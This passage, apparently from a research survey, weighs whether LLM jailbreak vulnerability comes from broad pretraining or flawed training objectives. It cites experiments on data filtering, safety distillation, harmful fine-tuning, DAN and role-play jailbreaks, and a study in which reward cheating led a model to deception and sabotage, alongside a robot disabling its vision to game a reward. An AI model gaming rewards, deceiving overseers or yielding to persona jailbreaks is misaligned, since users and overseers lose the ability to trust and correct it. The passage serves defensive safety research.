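where $p_l$ and $q_l$ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities at position $l$, and the last term keeps the student good at following instructions. If the student starts to write something harmful, the teacher corrects it from that point on. A student that only copied SafeLM's answers would never see such a case, because SafeLM rarely begins a harmful answer.

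The table shows the average attack success rates of models with 1.7 billion parameters before and after training on mathematics. The last column gives the average score on four tests of general ability.

| Model | Before | After | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |
| Ordinary model with safety fine-tuning | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
| Student corrected on its own answers by SafeLM | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |
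| Student that copied SafeLM's answers | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5% |
| Student corrected by an ordinary safety-tuned teacher | 1.8% | 15.8% | 48.1% |

The student that SafeLM corrected stayed much safer than the ordinary model while matching its general ability. SafeLM's safety therefore can't be due only to a lack of harmful knowledge, since part of it carried over to a student that had that knowledge. The last two rows show that the method needs both a teacher pretrained for safety and answers written by the student.

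Some of the benefit carried over to larger models from another family. After the mathematics training, the attack success rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was 11.9% with SafeLM's corrections and 16.7% with ordinary safety fine-tuning.

The protection was weak against deliberate attack. Shang and colleagues replaced part of the mathematics data with harmful examples. With one harmful example in ten, the student gave harmful answers to 51.0% of a separate set of test requests, and the ordinary model to 57.4%. From one in five upwards there was no real difference between them, while SafeLM itself was still at 23.2%. The student had been through ordinary pretraining and presumably still had the knowledge it started with. It learned from SafeLM to refuse more durably, but enough harmful data could undo that.

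The researchers then tried to transfer one model's lack of knowledge to another. They used one of the Deep Ignorance models as the teacher and Zephyr 7B, which contains knowledge of the dangerous biology, as the student. They compared the student with a copy of Zephyr treated with RMU. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions without the answer options, where lower is better.

| Model | Before mathematics training | After | General ability |
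|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Ignorance teacher | 24.6% | 25.2% | 42.2% |
| Zephyr after RMU | 28.1% | 36.3% | 56.9% |
| Zephyr taught by Deep Ignorance | 31.3% | 32.0% | 51.4% |

RMU looked better at first, but much of the knowledge returned during the first pass through the mathematics data. The student hardly changed, though it had lost general ability and scored 17.9% on mathematics, compared with 32.5% for the RMU model. Some of the biology also survived the distillation, since the student's starting score on biology was 31.3%.

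This is an improvement on RMU, but it doesn't show that the student's knowledge is gone. Lee and colleagues trained new networks, whereas Zephyr's existing parameters were only adjusted. Retraining on mathematics is also a mild test. A fair comparison with Deep Ignorance would be to retrain the student on biology papers and compare how quickly its score rose with the rate for a model that had no earlier training on them.

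### What developers filter

O'Brien and colleagues found that leading developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, have begun to say that they filter their pretraining data. None of the companies said precisely what it had removed, how, how much, or how it had checked the result. When one of their models refuses a request, outsiders therefore can't tell whether the model still has the knowledge to answer it.

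The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the team removed duplicate text to reduce memorisation, and also removed sexually explicit or otherwise unsuitable material and sensitive personal information. The team left filtering aimed at individual harms for future models. This is close to the opposite of what O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis implies, since explicit material largely affects how a model behaves, while weapons knowledge consists of facts. But companies also have legal and commercial reasons to remove explicit and personal material, whatever its effect on jailbreaks.

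For safety, Beam's developers relied more on later training. They trained one version of the model on safety data and another for general ability, then combined the two through distillation. Shang and colleagues used a similar method, except that Beam's safety teacher learned its refusals after pretraining. In Shang and colleagues' experiment, a student with that kind of teacher was no safer after mathematics training than a model with ordinary safety fine-tuning. That result may not apply to Beam, which is a different model trained with a different recipe.

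## Whether broad pretraining or a wrong training objective is to blame

Filtering experiments link a model's dangerous knowledge to the text it learned from, which supports blaming broad pretraining. Early AI safety researchers mostly expected trouble to come from the training objective.

### What early researchers expected to go wrong

In 2016, many people expected powerful AI to come from reinforcement learning, with rewards for things that are easy to measure. For example, a company might reward a system for profit, and the system might learn that extortion and political influence are profitable. In this scenario, the danger comes from the reward, regardless of what the system knew beforehand.

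Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, sorted accidents by where the design goes wrong, using a cleaning robot as their example. The designers may choose the wrong objective, so that a robot rewarded for finding no mess disables its own vision. They may know the right objective but lack the resources to check it often. Or the objective may be right, but the robot may behave badly because its training data are insufficient or "poorly curated", or its model is too simple.

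Weapons knowledge picked up from the web looks like a result of poor curation, but it differs from the typical examples of bad data in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which involve systems that lack knowledge. A robot that has never encountered a pet might try to wash one with soap, and a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings makes confident mistakes on noisy ones. A jailbroken model can interpret the unusual prompt and has the knowledge to answer it, and only its refusal fails in the unfamiliar setting. Amodei and colleagues did mention a language model that produces offensive text while confidently treating it as harmless. They also thought that systems that only make recommendations to people usually have limited potential for harm, which fits a speech recogniser better than a model that can explain how to attack a computer network.

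Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed learning the reward from people's feedback, as Ouyang and colleagues later did with GPT-3. They hoped that a correct reward would make a whole class of safety problems disappear, and gave a short proof that such a reward exists. If $H$ is the set of all courses of action that avoid those problems, a simple version of the reward is

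$$r(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h \in H \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

As long as $H$ contains at least one course of action, a system that maximises this reward perfectly always stays within $H$. For a chat model, $H$ could contain only courses of action that refuse every harmful request, in every fictional setting. A perfectly trained model would then resist all jailbreaks, whatever its pretraining data contained.

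Real training falls short of that maximum. Leike and colleagues use the term "reward-result gap" for cases in which the reward is right but the behaviour is still wrong, and they list inputs crafted by an attacker among the causes. They saw existing prose as a resource because a system could learn a lot about human intentions from it through unsupervised pretraining. They also thought that a system that had already learned concepts such as fairness and cooperation might be easier to align. But pretraining on that prose also exposes a system to the intentions of fraudsters and poisoners.

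Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, considered systems that learn a goal of their own. A system trained to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red may instead learn to look for red things. Its skill at navigating would carry over to a maze with blue doors, but it would use that skill to find the wrong objects. Mismatched generalisation in chat models is a similar failure.

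Hubinger and colleagues also argued that breadth adds to the risk. In their simplified model, training has a total effort $P$ to spend on $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs its own behaviour. It can spend $f(x)$ of that effort on a general ability to search for good actions, which then contributes $x$ in every situation. Training divides the remaining effort among the $N$ situations, so the total for each one is

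$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

One more unit of $x$ is worthwhile as long as it takes less than $N$ units of effort. Building a system that searches for its own solutions becomes more worthwhile as training becomes more varied, but such a system may pursue a goal its designers did not choose. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggested that many narrow AI services might be safer than one general system.

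They also came close to anticipating personas. They wrote that predicting what people do might require a process similar to human judgement, including its motives, and that training data produced by humans would make it useful to model people. But they worried that a system would begin to pursue goals of its own, whereas in a role-play jailbreak the user chooses the character.

### Early warnings about pretrained models

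The people who released language models were the first to face harmful abilities that did not come from training on rewards. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, the model had only been trained to predict text. OpenAI published only the smallest version at first, because people might use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI reported minimal evidence of misuse and explained why it later published the larger versions. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the delay as an attempt to allow time to test for bias and prepare for misuse. It recommends that a neutral third party decide who gets early access to new models.

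These warnings were right that the harmful ability came from pretraining. But GPT-2 had no refusals to bypass, so nobody had to ask whether safety training would remove the ability or only hide it. Two papers from 2021 came closer to that question. Askell and colleagues at Anthropic used sample conversations to get a base model to act as a helpful assistant, and Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind listed unsuitable training data among the ways designers can misspecify a language system.

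### The argument for breadth

The case for blaming breadth has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A model that learns to predict a broad sample of the web learns dangerous facts, and learns to write as people who would use them.
2. It learns both before its developers apply any reward for good behaviour.
3. Safety fine-tuning changes when the model uses this material but leaves most of it in place.
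4. Persona prompts, fictional scenes and a little further training can reverse that change.
5. Therefore the danger comes from broad pretraining, and a better reward would not remove it.

The experiments on refusal directions and harmful fine-tuning support the premises, most directly for small and medium-sized models. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) cites research suggesting that reinforcement learning changes how often a model uses the abilities it gained in pretraining but adds no new ones. That research concerned reasoning, so extending it to harmful knowledge is an inference.

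The weak point is the step to the conclusion. Safety training so far has been reversible, but a different reward might produce refusals that hold. The formula for the trained model's odds of answering shows what such a reward would have to do. If $O_0$ is the starting model's odds of giving a harmful answer rather than refusing, the trained model's odds stay below a chosen limit $\epsilon$ only if the reward for refusing exceeds the reward for answering by at least

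$$\beta \, \ln \frac{O_0}{\epsilon}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the starting model. Suppose the limit is one in a million. If the starting model is equally likely to answer or refuse, the gap must be about $14\beta$. If a persona prompt raises the starting odds to 1,000 to 1, the gap must be about $21\beta$.

Both sides can cite this result. A large enough reward gap suppresses any harmful answer, which supports blaming the reward. But the gap has to hold on every prompt an attacker can write, including those unlike anything in the safety training. A model that never learned the dangerous facts needs no reward gap to avoid revealing them, although it might still comply and make something up.

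A model gives a harmful answer only if it has the knowledge and fails to refuse, so removing either cause would prevent the answer. The dispute is therefore mostly about which cause developers can remove more reliably.

### Objections about objectives

One objection is that competing objectives are themselves a fault in the training objective. Wei and colleagues argue that larger models will not resolve the conflict because it comes from what training optimises. On this view, a persona prompt works because developers reward obedience as well as safety and haven't settled which should take priority.

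Defenders of the breadth argument can accept this and reply that developers want models to follow instructions and write fluently. On their view, the conflict becomes dangerous only when the model has harmful knowledge. A model with no knowledge of virology might also stop refusing when told to begin with a cheerful phrase, but the rest of its answer would be poorly informed.

Mismatched generalisation fits the breadth argument better, because it comes from broad pretraining. Wei and colleagues warn that larger models may make this failure worse unless safety training expands too. They propose "safety-capability parity", which means making safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. That would require changing the safety data as well as the objective.

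Ouyang and colleagues raised the more basic objection that next-token prediction is itself the wrong objective. Amodei and colleagues define an objective as wrong if maximising it leads to harm, even with perfect learning and unlimited data. Next-token prediction meets this definition because a perfect predictor of web text would accurately continue a poisoner's instructions.

Whether this counts against the breadth argument depends on whether "objective" includes the pretraining text. If it does, filtering corrects the objective, and the two diagnoses are the same. If the objective is only the rule for scoring predictions, O'Brien and colleagues kept it unchanged when they filtered out the biology papers, and the knowledge still largely disappeared. The narrower meaning is more useful because it separates the text from the scoring rule, and a developer can change either one.

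### Jailbreaks as adversarial examples

Another objection is that jailbreaks need no special explanation. Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that small, deliberate changes to an input can make a neural network fail, for example by mislabeling a picture. Carlini and colleagues (2023) studied these inputs, called adversarial examples, in chat models. They asked whether models that behave well with ordinary users still do so when someone searches for the worst possible input. An image classifier can be vulnerable to adversarial examples without being trained on web text, so the weakness does not depend on broad pretraining.

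Wei and colleagues point out that adversarial examples are usually meant to cause a mistake, whereas jailbreaks are meant to bring out an ability that developers wanted to suppress. One jailbreak prompt can also work with many requests, and people can usually understand it. The results with fictional characters fit this description, since prompts using villains and egoists got past refusals far more often than those using heroes. That pattern is hard to explain if the prompts were arbitrary disturbances. Automated attacks that add strings of nonsense to a request look much more like traditional adversarial examples.

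The adversarial view explains why a refusal can fail, but not where the answer comes from. An adversarial input makes an image classifier give a wrong label, whereas a jailbroken chat model can give correct instructions only if it has learned them or can work them out.

The adversarial view also gives developers a reason to filter pretraining data. Leike and colleagues described adversarial training, in which a model trains on the inputs that fool it, as the most effective defence known in 2018. But they noted that nobody had a general definition of an adversarial change, and that covering the failures might require an impractical amount of data. If refusals share this weakness, some prompts will probably always get past them, so what the model knows matters more.

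### Bad rewards that bring out bad characters

Broad pretraining is least convincing as an explanation for reward cheating. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' study, the reward was wrong in the ordinary sense that the model could earn it by cheating, and the damage spread well beyond programming. Filtering weapons research out of the pretraining data would not have prevented this.

If the persona account is right, pretraining still contributed, because the model learned about dishonest characters from it. The faulty reward would explain why the model changed, and the pretraining text would explain why the change included deception and sabotage. No experiment described here has given the same faulty reward to two models that differ only in how many dishonest characters appear in their pretraining text, so the size of each contribution is unknown.

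Broad pretraining can explain why a model knows dangerous facts, even if the reward used in later training had no errors. But this doesn't show that later rewards are harmless, because a bad reward can make a model malicious without teaching it any dangerous facts.

### Changing the data or changing the objective

The clearest way to separate the two causes is to change one and hold the other fixed. Deep Ignorance filtered the training data and kept the prediction loss, and the filtered models contained much less knowledge of dangerous biology than the unfiltered one. This is good evidence that the knowledge depends on the training text. However, the experiment used base models, so it does little to explain why a role-play prompt works on a chat model.

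In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared six training objectives while keeping the tasks, models and other training settings the same. They fine-tuned five small and medium-sized chat models on harmless tasks in mathematics, engineering, law and computer security, in runs of 25,000 to 800,000 tokens. They then tested each model with harmful requests under five simple jailbreaks, including DAN, a role-play prompt and an encyclopaedia article.

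The comparison included supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and inoculation prompting. In this case, inoculation prompting meant that some of the training prompts asked for bad behaviours such as faulty logic. Another objective adds a penalty to supervised fine-tuning for departing from the original model. Conditional fine-tuning labels examples with a safe or unsafe marker and uses the marker again when the model answers.

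The sixth objective, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), combines the supervised loss with a comparison between a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. In the form that Vennemeyer and colleagues give, the loss for a prompt $x$ is

$$-\log p(y^+ \mid x) - \lambda \log \sigma\big(\log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x)\big)$$

The first term makes the preferred answer more probable, and the second raises its probability relative to the rejected one. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term.

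After runs of up to 50,000 tokens, the choice of objective made little difference to safety, and the results depended mostly on the model. Vennemeyer and colleagues report that differences between the objectives appeared after 200,000 to 400,000 tokens. Attack success rates rose fastest with supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, and were lowest with ORPO. At 800,000 tokens of mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B trained with ORPO had an attack success rate of 8.7% and solved 60.0% of the problems. With inoculation prompting, the figures were 9.3% and 73.5%. ORPO was therefore slightly safer but 13.5 points less accurate, and Vennemeyer and colleagues recommend inoculation prompting as the practical default.

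Their averages support this account less strongly. The table shows the attack success rate on Llama, averaged over all attacks and training lengths.

| Objective | Mathematics | Engineering | Law | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.5% | 11.9% | 12.3% | 12.4% |
| Penalty for departing from the original | 11.5% | 11.0% | 12.0% | 11.7% |
| Conditional fine-tuning | 9.5% | 10.8% | 12.3% | 11.8% |
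| Inoculation prompting | 10.1% | 12.4% | 11.8% | 11.2% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 9.1% | 10.9% | 12.3% | 11.6% |
| ORPO | 6.8% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 11.5% |

The margins of error are 1 to 2 points either way, so the table shows no clear difference between the objectives in engineering, law and computer security. In mathematics, ORPO has the lowest rate, but supervised fine-tuning has a lower rate than inoculation prompting or the penalty, both of which Vennemeyer and colleagues describe as safer. Averaging in the short runs would shrink a difference that appears only in long ones, but it would not by itself reverse the order.

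The study also measured changes in personality, using questions that test for narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, which psychologists group as the "Dark Triad". After 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, models trained with supervised fine-tuning gave more answers that matched these traits, even though their training consisted of correct solutions to mathematics problems. Inoculation prompting did not prevent the change, but ORPO and the penalty for departing from the original model almost completely did. Truthfulness, toxicity and gender bias changed little under most objectives, so the shift was specific to certain traits.

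Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that inoculation prompting may work only on prompts that resemble the bad behaviour it names, and a personality question does not resemble it. They present this and their other explanations as hypotheses, since they did not examine the models' internal activity.

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, the preference methods were also trained on unsafe answers, which formed the rejected half of some pairs. ORPO's advantage over supervised fine-tuning may therefore come partly from extra safety data. Direct preference optimisation used such pairs too but reportedly did much worse than ORPO in long runs, so comparing those two methods gives better evidence that the objective itself matters.

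The study can show that the training objective affects how quickly harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals. Because all the models had already been through broad pretraining and safety training, it can't show how much danger would remain in a model pretrained on less text, or whether the developers' original safety reward was wrong. It also covers only medium-sized models and simple, single-message jailbreaks.

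A third kind of experiment changes the objective during pretraining. Vennemeyer and colleagues cite Korbak and colleagues (2023), who trained models to take account of human preference scores while learning from the pretraining text. This made the models safer without making them less capable. The result supports the objection that plain next-token prediction is the wrong objective, at least for behaviour, but it doesn't show whether such a model would also lose dangerous facts.

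To measure how the two causes combine, researchers could make two versions of both a filtered and an unfiltered base model, one with safety training on mostly plain requests and one with safety training that covers many personas and fictional settings. They could then test all four models with role-play prompts and harmful fine-tuning. If broad safety training protected the unfiltered model against role-play as well as filtering did, a better objective would be enough for a model that users can only prompt. The fine-tuning tests would show whether it is also enough when users can train the model. Shang and colleagues partly answered this second question with a student model that kept its refusals through harmless training but lost most of its advantage when one in ten training examples was harmful.

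### What follows in practice

For an open-weight model, a developer's choice of training objective offers limited protection, because anyone who downloads the model can train it on a different objective. The developer does control what the model learns before release. Filtering the pretraining data by subject and testing what the base model knows before adding refusals are therefore most valuable for these models. A staged release, like GPT-2's, also makes more sense for them, because a developer can't take back parameters once people have downloaded them.

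The developer of a closed model keeps control of the objective and so has more options. If the reward is at fault, the developer can extend safety training to more kinds of prompt and penalise changes during customers' fine-tuning. Another argument by Leike and colleagues supports using separate classifiers. They observed that blocking an action can work better than penalising it, because a larger reward elsewhere can outweigh the penalty. A classifier can block a dangerous answer even when the model's training to stay in character outweighs its safety training.

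Filtering also has a long-term weakness. Taylor et al. (2016) argued that safety methods for advanced systems should not depend on a system's ignorance of a fact it could discover. A filtered model may read the missing paper in its prompt, and a more capable one might work out the paper's contents. Filtering can still delay misuse, but developers would need other protections as models improve.

A wrong diagnosis would waste developers' effort. If they blame only the reward, they may keep training against new role-play prompts while the model retains dangerous knowledge that the next prompt could elicit. They may also blame only the data, and remove the virology papers but still reward the model for cheating on its coding tests.
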